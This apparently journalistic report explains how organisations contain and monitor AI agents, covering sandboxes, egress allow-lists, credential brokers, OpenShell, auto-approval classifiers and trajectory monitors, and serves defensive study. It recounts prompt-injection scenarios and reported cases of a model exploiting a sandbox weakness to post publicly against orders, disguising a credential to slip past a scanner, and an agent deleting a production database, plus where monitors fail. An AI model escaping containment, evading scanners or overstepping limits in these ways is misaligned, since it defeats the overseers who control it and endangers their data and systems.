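The agencies' strictest recommendation, in the introduction, is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In the conclusion, they give the milder advice to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks. In much of the guidance in between, they assume that some agents will do more. For example, they recommend that several agents as well as a person agree to high-stakes actions, which would have little purpose if agents were never used for high-stakes work.

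The table applies both versions to some office tasks, using the agencies' own suggestion to classify actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility.

| Task | If something goes wrong | Low-risk tasks only | Low-risk tasks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer staff questions about the expenses policy | Someone corrects the answer | Yes | Good first task |
| Match invoices to purchase orders | A clerk corrects the match, but the agent has read supplier prices | No, if the prices are sensitive | Early, without email or web access |
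| Pay known suppliers up to £200 | The company asks for its money back | Doubtful | Later, with a daily cap |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The next payment may go to a fraudster | No | Leave it with a person |

The agencies suggest that organisations ask whether an agent is the right tool before giving it a task. An ordinary program can match invoices that arrive in a standard format, and organisations could stop some low-value processes altogether.

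Many firms have probably gone past the stricter limit already. NIST lists customer service, enterprise security and software development among the uses of agents, and all of these often involve sensitive data or systems. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, many firms also reported that humans review riskier actions, which implies that their agents attempt them. The survey does not show how serious those actions were, and there is little other evidence on what firms delegate to agents.

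The PocketOS case suggests that deployers should apply the limit by judging how much damage an agent could do with any access it can find. Fixing a credential mismatch in a staging environment sounds low-risk, and a manager following either version might well have approved it. The risk came from a production key that the agent could find. For the same reason, running a coding agent on a laptop full of live keys is high-risk even if its only job is to correct spelling.

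### Whether the advice is too cautious or too general

The best argument for caution is that nobody can yet test agents well. The agencies say current evaluation methods can miss critical problems and give different results after small changes in wording, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". An agent may also act differently when given the same prompt twice. An organisation that can't estimate how often its agent will fail has good reason to limit it to tasks where failures do little damage. TechRadar's columnist counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half affected an outside party. If the companies that build the models have this much trouble, an ordinary business that gives agents broad permissions should not expect to do better.

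The guidance is very hard to put into practice as written, because it contains more than 100 recommended practices for the four stages, excluding the appendix, and doesn't rank them or estimate what they cost. A company the size of PocketOS might reasonably start with expiring credentials and an independent backup, but the guidance gives cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code much the same prominence as basic limits on access. It also lists written "do-not-do" rules alongside controls enforced by the systems an agent calls. A hurried deployer may choose the written rules because they are easier, even though they offer weaker protection.

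In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how least privilege can work when no one can fully predict which actions an agent will need. More detail would not solve this problem. If the deployer grants only the access it foresees, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more, and people will tire of answering. If it grants enough for every eventuality, the agent will have too much access, like the procurement agent. Narrow tasks with predictable steps largely avoid this dilemma, which is a practical reason to start with them, besides limiting the harm a failure could do.

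A strict ban could also backfire. NIST observes that consumers will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy. Employees are likely to behave similarly. If a company forbids agents for most work and offers no approved alternative, some staff will run them under their own logins, and those agents won't appear in any registry.

On balance, the milder version is the better rule for most organisations. The agencies say they are cautious because standards and testing are still immature, and an organisation can raise the limit for a particular task once it has enforced controls around that task. The stricter version makes more sense where an error could injure someone or shut down an essential service, because correcting the error later would not make up for the harm.

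### What US bodies had added by December 2026

NIST has concentrated on identity. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins a project of this kind. In August, NIST used the first post in a series on agents to criticise shared passwords, long-lived keys, broad access and overuse of human approval, all of which it considers old problems. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse.

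On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document's title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order had told US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents, but the joint guidance of May came earlier.

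The practices mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents, though they can also apply to deployers. They define a control incident as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. The PocketOS deletion would probably fit this definition, but the procurement case would not, because actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed by the attacker. A deployer that copies the definition into its incident plan therefore needs a separate entry for manipulated agents. TechRadar's columnist also complains that the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent works through. His company sells security services, but a deployer does usually control the records of those accounts and tokens, even when a supplier hosts the agent.

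*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out the ten tenets on 27 October. Like the May guidance, they call for separate identities, minimal and temporary access, and human involvement when the stakes are higher. They also require agents' actions to be logged in a record that the agents cannot alter. They are more permissive about the choice of tasks, since organisations are to apply them according to the risk of each agent's transactions, environment and data. NIST acknowledges that existing technology does not yet fully meet every tenet.

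The NCCoE plans to test commercially available products in its laboratory and then publish a practice guide with worked examples and build details. The guide would address much of the complaint that official advice is too general. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as "Soliciting Comments".

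## Containing a coding agent

NIST has not yet published its worked examples, but OpenAI's guide for heads of security includes a small one that shows how several limits work together. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that reads incoming data. The code is in a private repository, a shared store of every version of the company's code. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change that people can inspect before someone merges it into the main version. It may not bypass security controls or put code into production.

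The repository also contains text telling the agent to install a dependency (outside code that the program would rely on) that the company has not approved, and to disable a security test. The dependency is the more urgent danger because it may run its own code during installation, with whatever access the agent has. It could also reach customers later in the finished product. Disabling the test causes no immediate harm, but it could let a later security flaw into the main version unnoticed.

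### Why limits in the harness are weak

The model may recognise the text as hostile and ignore it, and good standing instructions make that more likely but not certain. The chip maker NVIDIA has a red team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Over six months, it assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. According to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the defence the team met most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging inputs or outputs. The team reliably defeated both, often just by making a harmful request look like legitimate work. A second model may still help to judge a whole run, but it can be wrong for the same reasons as the first.

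A harness can also apply fixed rules, such as a list of permitted commands. For the parser job, that list has to include the command that runs the tests. The harness checks the command against the list and starts it, and the test program then runs as a separate process. It can open files, connect to the network and start further programs without the model making another tool call.

The harness can inspect a tool call before it runs, but it can't monitor or control what the resulting process does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the main reason to enforce limits in the operating system. The problem is worst for coding agents because they routinely write and run new code.

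An operating system does not have this gap. Every process must go through the kernel, the system's core program, to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel can block the attempt no matter how the process started. Similarly, every merge request goes through the repository server, so the server's rules apply whether the request comes from the harness, a script the agent wrote or someone with a stolen key.

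### Isolating files and processes

The agent's commands should run in a sandbox that contains a copy of the repository, the tools for the job and very little else. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where the security boundary lies. Some rely on the machine's own kernel, some rely on a programming language's runtime, and some give the agent a separate kernel. Language runtimes are a poor fit for coding agents, which need to run many kinds of ordinary programs. The other two kinds compare as follows.

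| Kind of sandbox | How it confines the agent | How the agent could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The machine's kernel checks each process against a list of permitted files and actions | A flaw in the kernel, which the agent's code shares with everything else on the machine |
| Container | The kernel gives the agent's processes their own view of files, networks and other processes | The same kind of flaw, because the kernel is still shared |
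| Small virtual machine (microVM) | The agent's code runs on its own minimal kernel | A flaw in the program that runs the virtual machine |

Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but doesn't rank operating-system sandboxes because their relative strength depends on the attack. Amazon uses microVMs to run customers' code in its cloud. NVIDIA's guidance recommends separate kernels for agents too, because an agent that runs arbitrary code can attack a shared kernel directly.

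The kind of sandbox matters less if its rules are too loose. NVIDIA treats it as mandatory to block the agent from writing outside its workspace and from changing the configuration files of agent tools, wherever those files are. It also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, which might have kept the agent at PocketOS away from the token it used to delete the database.

If the unapproved package did run in such a sandbox, it could read the parser's source code, but not the developer's saved passwords or other projects. It could also leave something behind that affects the next task. NVIDIA therefore suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding a longer-lived one on a schedule, for example weekly.

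### Blocking the download

The package should not get that far, because the agent has to download it first. An egress control can send all the sandbox's traffic through a proxy, a program that blocks any destination not on an allow-list. For the parser job, the list might contain the repository server, the model supplier and an internal server with copies of approved packages. The package named in the hostile text isn't on the internal server, and the public download site isn't on the list, so the installation fails and the proxy records the attempt.

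If the company had instead approved a harmful package by mistake, the package's code would run, but it could not connect to its author's server to deliver stolen files or receive orders. Where egress rules were tight, NVIDIA's team had to work entirely through the agent, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. The team reports this from its own attacks but gives no figures.

An allow-list does not control what the agent sends to a permitted destination. If the list includes a public code-hosting site because the agent needs one project there, the agent can also upload to other projects unless the proxy checks the account and the type of request. An internal service that several agents can write to may also become an unintended channel between them, as happened in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix,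 quoted in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, lets his agents communicate only on "very specific ports to a very specific target".

### Keeping keys away from the model

To open a draft pull request, the agent needs a credential for the repository server. Developers commonly store credentials in environment variables, which programs in the runtime can read. NVIDIA's team calls this reasonable when only the company's own code runs there, but an agent that can run commands can read the variables too. The team found credentials in environment variables, saved files and command histories. Even when egress controls blocked the network, the team could often get an agent to reveal credentials in its chat replies.

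A credential broker keeps credentials out of the sandbox. In one common design, the agent sends its request without a credential, and the broker checks which task the request belongs to, where it is going and what it would do. If the request is allowed for that task, the broker adds a short-lived credential and forwards the request. The agent receives only the server's response, so an attacker can't steal the credential from the model's context or the workspace.

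For the parser job, the credential might cover one repository, permit a new branch and a draft pull request, and expire after an hour. An attacker who copied it could propose changes to that repository for up to an hour. With the developer's personal token, the attacker could reach everything the developer can, possibly for months.

The broker grants any permitted request, even if hostile code in the sandbox is making it, such as a request to open a draft pull request. OpenAI also warns that shutting off the broker only prevents new credentials from being issued. Existing credentials work until they expire or someone revokes them, and revoking them does not stop a run already under way. After an attack, responders have to stop the run and revoke its credentials separately.

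### From person to task to agent to action

The broker can make these decisions only if it can identify which agent sent the request and on whose behalf. OpenAI describes an agent's identity as several linked facts rather than a single login. These include the agent's software, runtime and current task, and often identifiers for the client program and the session.

When the proxy refuses the package, a useful log entry would let an investigator trace the refusal to the agent, the task and the developer. It might record that developer 212 started task 4127, "fix parser bug, propose only", and that version 3.2 of the coding agent, running in sandbox 88, requested the package for that task.

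Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an IBM design that records the person as the subject of an action and the agent as its actor. This record is accurate only if the right person is identified at the start. NVIDIA's team found several agents that held individual employees' credentials but accepted requests from any authorised user of the internal network. A colleague could use such an agent to act with someone else's access, and the systems it acted on might then record the wrong person, so the team recommends restricting each agent to named users.

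### Why the agent can propose but not merge

The agent can get much further with the instruction to disable the security test than with the instruction to install the package. Its job is to edit files in the workspace, so a sandbox that permits the bug fix will usually permit a change to a test as well. The edit needs no network connection or key. The agent could disable the test, run the remaining tests and open a draft pull request with no failing tests.

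The important limit here is on the repository server, which a company can configure to accept a change to the main version only after required checks have passed and an authorised person has approved it. The agent's credential lets it propose a change but not approve or merge one. The server also has to run the security test from a copy the agent cannot edit, because otherwise the agent could pass the check by disabling the test. The company can also require the security team to approve any change to the test files. The parser fix would then wait until someone has looked at the deleted test.

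This follows OpenAI's general advice to place a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Every change to the main version must pass through the repository server, even if it arrives by a route nobody foresaw. Even a merged change need not go live if the company keeps production keys separate from test keys, which PocketOS did not do.

OpenAI concedes that the agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change. A reviewer who expects a ten-line parser fix has a fair chance of noticing a missing test but is much less likely to notice a subtle flaw in the fix itself. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance does not cover manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. Containment therefore protects the company's machines and live product from the agent, but a careless reviewer can still approve bad code.

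### When a connector gains new powers

The agent may also need to read the original bug report in the company's ticket system. It reaches the system through a connector, which often uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to offer its functions to agents as tools. The connector supplies the function descriptions that the harness passes to the model.

Suppose the company approved a connector that could search and read tickets. Six months later, the connector's supplier adds a function that posts replies to customers. Nobody at the company changes a setting, but the next time the agent starts, the model receives a description of the new function and can call it. The agent can now read private code and write to outsiders. Egress control will not block a reply containing that code, because the ticket system is on the allow-list.

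OpenAI recommends using a registry and a gateway. The registry lists each approved function with its owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. The gateway sits between the agents and their connectors and passes on only calls that match the registry. If a connector adds a reply function, for example, the gateway blocks calls to it because it isn't in the registry, until the connector's owner has reviewed the change.

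The review also has to cover combinations of functions, such as reading code and sending messages. OpenAI warns that an agent with both command-line access and unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

A gateway can miss a change if a function keeps its name and inputs but starts to do something different on the supplier's server. A read-only credential for the ticket system helps because the system then rejects any reply the connector tries to post. OpenAI prefers skills (packaged instructions and scripts for agents) that the organisation owns and that have known reviewers over skills downloaded from public collections.

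### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

An agent can also cause harm without breaking out of its sandbox, if a program outside it trusts what the agent writes. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, writes in an SC Media column that his researchers presented seven sandbox escapes involving popular coding tools at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. The failures came from interactions between restricted agents and trusted software outside their sandboxes. He concludes that the security boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output.

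Pillar works in agent security and has an interest in such findings, but NVIDIA's red team describes the same weakness. According to its guidance, many coding tools sandbox only the agent's command line, so extensions, start-up scripts and some file-editing functions often run outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions. This is why the guidance requires that agents be unable to change configuration files, even if the user clicks "approve".

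For the parser job, the company should list every program that handles the agent's files after the agent has finished with them, including the developer's editor and the build server, which turns code into a working program and runs its tests. The build server will execute the agent's draft before anyone has merged it, and it may hold more valuable keys than the agent had. It therefore needs its own sandbox and egress control, and test builds should run without production keys.

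### What the limits cost developers

Running a coding agent's tool calls in microVMs adds little computing time. *Before the Tool Call*, a paper on checking agents' actions in advance, gives a start-up time of about 150 milliseconds for one commercial microVM service. At that speed, a run that made 200 tool calls and started a new microVM for each would spend 30 seconds on start-up. NVIDIA also says that virtualisation overhead is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

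The greater burden of sandboxing is on developers' time and patience. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and found that fewer than 40% of those 68 ran their agents in a sandbox. The barriers they reported included sharing files between their computer and the sandbox, and setting up their tools again inside it. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university course. He calls the results an informal signal, and used them to design his own sandbox.

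Approval requests are a further burden. NVIDIA, like NIST, warns against reflexive approval, but it also says that actions that break the isolation rules must be approved separately each time, which means more requests. Developers can follow both pieces of advice if routine actions don't need approval. NVIDIA suggests letting the agent work freely in its workspace except on configuration files, allowing the specific outside resources a task needs, and blocking access to the most sensitive files. A person then reviews only the remaining actions. If an agent needs 30 packages in a day and 28 are on the internal server, the developer reviews two requests instead of 30.

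OpenAI warns that staff may turn to less governed tools, even without a ban, if controls make legitimate work difficult. If a harmless package takes a week to approve, a developer with a deadline might copy the repository to a personal laptop and run an agent there without any of these limits. The company would then be worse off than with a slightly broader allow-list. OpenAI advises telling people which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. Answering exception requests quickly matters just as much. There is little evidence on how often developers bypass the rules, but the low use of sandboxes in Prasakis's survey suggests that many will not accept much inconvenience for security.

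A company can start without buying a special product. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that organisations can build a sandbox from familiar controls such as firewall rules and separate network segments. For a small company with a coding agent, a disposable virtual machine, a short allow-list and a protected main version of the code would contain most of the attack in OpenAI's example.

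### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

NVIDIA, which sells chips for running AI, also offers several of these layers ready-made. In March 2026 it announced OpenShell, an open-source runtime which it says can run existing coding agents without changes to their code. On 28 September NVIDIA (2026) combined OpenShell with Sentry, a monitor that runs on separate hardware, as the Open Agent Safety Platform. NVIDIA cites recent cases in which AI companies' agents broke out of test environments, and compares the platform to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating pages instead of trusting their authors.

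*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenShell works. The developer uses a component called the gateway to create an agent and set its policies and credentials. The gateway starts a supervisor for each agent, outside the agent's sandbox. Inside the sandbox, a small helper process intercepts each attempted network connection and passes it to the supervisor. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor adds any credential and opens the real connection. If the parser agent tried to download the unapproved package, the supervisor would refuse.

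An operator can update OpenShell's network rules while the agent works, but OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, according to NVIDIA's documentation. An agent can also request more network access. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging product Slack so that a person can approve or reject requests for extra permissions, according to The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026).

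Sentry runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a processor separate from the one running the agent. In one of NVIDIA's server designs, it sits between the agent and its model, where it can watch the traffic and quarantine an agent that tries to leave its software boundary. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry needs supported hardware. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details to support the claim that it can contain an agent within milliseconds. Most deployers will therefore find OpenShell more relevant.

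The most direct evidence that OpenShell works comes from NVIDIA's own test. Biometric Update reports that attacking agents tried to gain write access to a protected repository in ten sessions of 30 minutes and two of two hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The wrong approval is a good reason to place a fixed check behind a reviewing model. But by the 3/*n* rule, zero breaches in twelve sessions is compatible with a true breach rate as high as one in four, and the test provides little evidence of how OpenShell would perform against skilled human attackers.

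NVIDIA also told Reuters that OpenShell could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*. Nobody can check this without rerunning the incident. The agents in that case combined several vulnerabilities with stolen credentials, so whether OpenShell would have stopped them depends partly on whether it had exploitable flaws of its own.

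*Steerability via constraints* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, calls OpenShell's features broader and better tested than those of the paper's own prototype, but notes that OpenShell does not use machine learning to inspect the content of messages to and from the model. The paper leaves a systematic comparison for later.

Abdollahi and colleagues, of Imperial College London and Microsoft, argue that a supervisor's controls are only as strong as the isolation between it and the agent. If the two run in separate containers on one machine, an agent that takes over the machine can take over the supervisor too. Their system, Airlock, puts OpenShell's supervisor and the agent in separate virtual machines, which the processor's hardware isolates from each other and from the host. In tests on a development board, file performance and the delay on small network messages worsened by less than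 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. Airlock does not prevent the agent from misusing services it has permission to use, so the repository server would still need to reject the merge.

Neither paper reports an attack on OpenShell, so they do not show how well it would resist one. NVIDIA lists more than 100 organisations working with the platform, including Anthropic and Microsoft, which shows interest in it but not that it is effective. The software is also very new. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* records that version 0.1.6, released on 27 October, was the first whose gateway will not start unless the operator has configured authentication. A company that installed an earlier version should update it and check who could reach the gateway, since anyone who controls the gateway can set the agents' policies.

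## Monitoring the whole run: OpenAI's experience with a long-running model

Containment limits what an agent can reach, but the agent can still misuse access it is meant to have, and a persistent agent may find gaps in the containment. OpenAI ran into both problems in 2026 with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. By OpenAI's account, the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model, then paused that use because the model did things that tests before deployment had not revealed.

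### A public post and a private answer

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a method that improved the result significantly. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the result.

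The model put the contest's instructions ahead of the user's order, so they had the same effect as a prompt injection, although nobody wrote them to trick an agent. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Several later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, the model was solving a problem and found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. It stated this purpose in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, which makes this a clear example of an agent knowingly crossing a limit.

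According to OpenAI, each step in such a run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A reviewer must therefore ask not only whether each action is allowed, but also "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The scanner worked the first time, but a check that keeps no record of its last refusal treats the next attempt as a new request, and a model that runs for hours can make many attempts.

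OpenAI made four changes before it restored limited access. It turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models got worse at this during long runs. Finally, it added a monitor that follows each run as it develops and made long runs easier for users to inspect.

### Why approving each action fails

A person who approves actions one at a time has the same difficulty as the scanner. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to email to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to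 send email and the file name looks ordinary. The only thing wrong with the email is where the report's contents came from, several steps earlier.

Reviewers approve fewer bad requests when they have more information, but they take longer to decide. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the user's original restriction and a full log approved 32.5%. Those who saw the same facts arranged around the consequence of the action approved 24.2%, although the drop from 32.5% could be due to chance. The median decision took about 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the last display. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 200 requests a day would take nearly two hours.

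In practice, people don't spend that long. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence that people review too quickly, because most of the commands are probably safe.

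Anthropic's August article describes a more telling experiment. A research vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been hastier from the start. Even so, the refusal rate is far too low to rely on routine approval as a safeguard.

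Users do look harder at some decisions. They reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but 3% of its requests to approve a single action. Many avoid the single requests by switching off permission checks, which are off from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions.

### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer to replace most of these prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. OpenAI calls such reviewers "guardian agents" in its guide for heads of security.

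Anthropic's version is called auto mode. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without checks. For most other actions, a model called a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then decides whether to allow each action before it runs. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and withholds tool results because they may contain injected instructions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over the approvals.

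OpenAI's version, Auto-review, checks only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. According to OpenAI's documentation, an enterprise can adapt the reviewer's policy to its own rules.

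How often these reviewers miss something depends heavily on the test. Anthropic tested auto mode on the commands from its experiment, 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped, and synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a harsher test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios from software operations.

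| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands in the coding study | Human testers | 86% |
| The same commands | Auto mode | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overstepping | Auto mode, early version | 17% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | Auto mode | 7% |
| Synthetic cases of overstepping | Auto-review | 10% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios | Auto mode | 81% |

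Anthropic calls the 17% the "honest number", but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from a second-hand account, and the scenarios were ambiguous by design. According to that account, one cause is that an agent can make risky changes by editing project files, and auto mode doesn't send those edits to the classifier. Anthropic's description of auto mode makes this explanation plausible.

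In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. A person reading the same transcript, or any monitor that has to infer consent, could make the same mistake.

Auto mode considers earlier tool calls but still judges one proposed action at a time. Auto-review never examines what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on it to protect against a model that hides its intentions. OpenAI's guide says that a reviewing model should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

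### How a trajectory monitor follows a run

OpenAI has described its trajectory monitor only in outline. The monitor reads the whole run as it develops, looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary, and can pause the session. Hossain and colleagues describe their monitor in more detail, and the email to the auditor shows how its parts work together.

The monitor needs a record of the task and its limits. Before the agent starts, the system stores the user's request and the restriction "summary totals only" where the agent can't change them. This is especially useful in long runs, when the agent may lose track of its instructions.

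The monitor also needs a reliable account of events. A recorder outside the agent captures each tool call with its actual inputs and effects, and the monitor ignores the agent's description of its work. This record misses what a program does after the agent starts it, but the operating system's kernel can log that. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) points out that earlier studies of trajectory monitors had not paired tool-call records with kernel logs from the same sessions.

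As the run continues, the monitor tracks which data the agent has opened, who has received access and where each file came from. When the agent creates a file, the monitor assumes that anything the agent used to make it may be inside:

origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ origins(input 2) ∪ …

The sign ⊇ means "includes at least". The report for the auditor therefore keeps its link to the full invoice rows, even if the agent calls it a summary.

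An action with consequences outside the run triggers the check. When the agent tries to email the report, the monitor determines that this would send the auditor a file made from full invoice rows, then compares that effect with the stored restriction and finds a violation. If part of the record were missing, the result would be "unknown", which Hossain and colleagues keep separate so that missing evidence doesn't count as evidence of safety. A monitor can also react to a pattern, such as repeated attempts at something it has already refused.

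The pause must come early enough to prevent harm. *PASTABench* (2026), a collection of 1,139 runs for testing monitors, marks the turn in each run where the first sign of risk appears and the turn where continuing would cause irreversible harm. An alert between these turns can prevent the harm, but a later one can only help with the clean-up. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a monitor that stops the agent before its next step and returns it to the point before the error, so the agent doesn't have to restart the whole task. This works well for edits to files, but it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

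In OpenAI's system, the monitor then alerts the user, who examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task best, but also wants the job finished and may have given the improper order, like the insider who asked an agent to erase firewall logs. A deployer could let users settle minor alerts and send alerts about confidential data or disabled safeguards to its security team.

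The decision to stop should normally affect only one agent. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for supervising agents, says in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* that a misbehaving agent is more often stuck in a loop than attacking anything. He compares stopping every agent to shutting down an assembly plant because one machine has a fault.

### Rules, reviewing models and anomaly detection

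A monitor can judge a run by fixed rules, by asking another model, or by comparing the run statistically with earlier ones.

| Method | Cost and delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules over sequences | Low. Hossain and colleagues' monitor took a median of 24 milliseconds per check | Sequences that nobody wrote a rule for, vague restrictions, gaps in the record |
| Reviewing model | High. The model must read a long transcript, perhaps many times in one run | Persuasive or injected text, mistaken judgements about consent |
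| Anomaly detection | Usually low for each check, but someone must collect and update records of normal runs | Harmful runs that look ordinary, and new but legitimate work that looks strange |

Rules work best when a deployer can state the forbidden combination exactly, such as "no external email from a run that has opened payroll records". The deployer can test such a rule and explain each alert. But a rule about email won't stop an agent from publishing the same records on a website.

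A reviewing model can recognise a route that nobody foresaw, because it can consider what the run is for. In *StepGuard* (2026), for example, the model must say what the agent based its decisions on, whether the run serves a legitimate goal of the user, and what concretely happened. If the run is unsafe, it must also identify the first or main unsafe action. These judgements are hard even for the best models. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models had an F1 score of only 76.7% when they classified whole runs as safe or unsafe. F1 combines the share of unsafe runs they caught with the share of their alarms that were correct.

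Statistical methods are used to detect runs that are drifting towards a safety violation. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a Markov chain, a model in which a process moves from one state to another with fixed probabilities. One of the states is a safety violation, which the run cannot leave. In an invented example, an agent has read customer records, and each further step has a 2% chance of leaking them and an 8% chance of ending the task safely. The chance that the run eventually ends in a leak is 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. The monitor calculates such probabilities in advance, so during a run it only has to look up the one for the current state. In the paper's tests it detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%.

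Anomaly detection is harder on difficult tasks. *TrajAD* notes that complex reasoning can look much like a pointless loop to a monitor that doesn't understand the content. A long-running agent bought for difficult problems will produce many runs with this kind of reasoning.

The most direct evidence that a monitor needs memory comes from simulated office tasks. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It caught 69 (86%), but only 16 (20%) when they removed its memory of the run, and 48 (60%) when they removed its record of where files came from.

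The experiment also let the monitor block actions. Two small language models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs without the monitor, and in 6 and 7 with it. Blocking also reduced the number of tasks each model completed in its 120 harmless runs by four. The monitor did much worse with an incomplete record. It caught only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and because it also blocked every "unknown", 77% of harmless runs finished. Each run was limited to 15 actions, so the experiment can't show how well such a monitor would follow an agent for hours.

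### How false alarms add up

If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless action with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of *n* actions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

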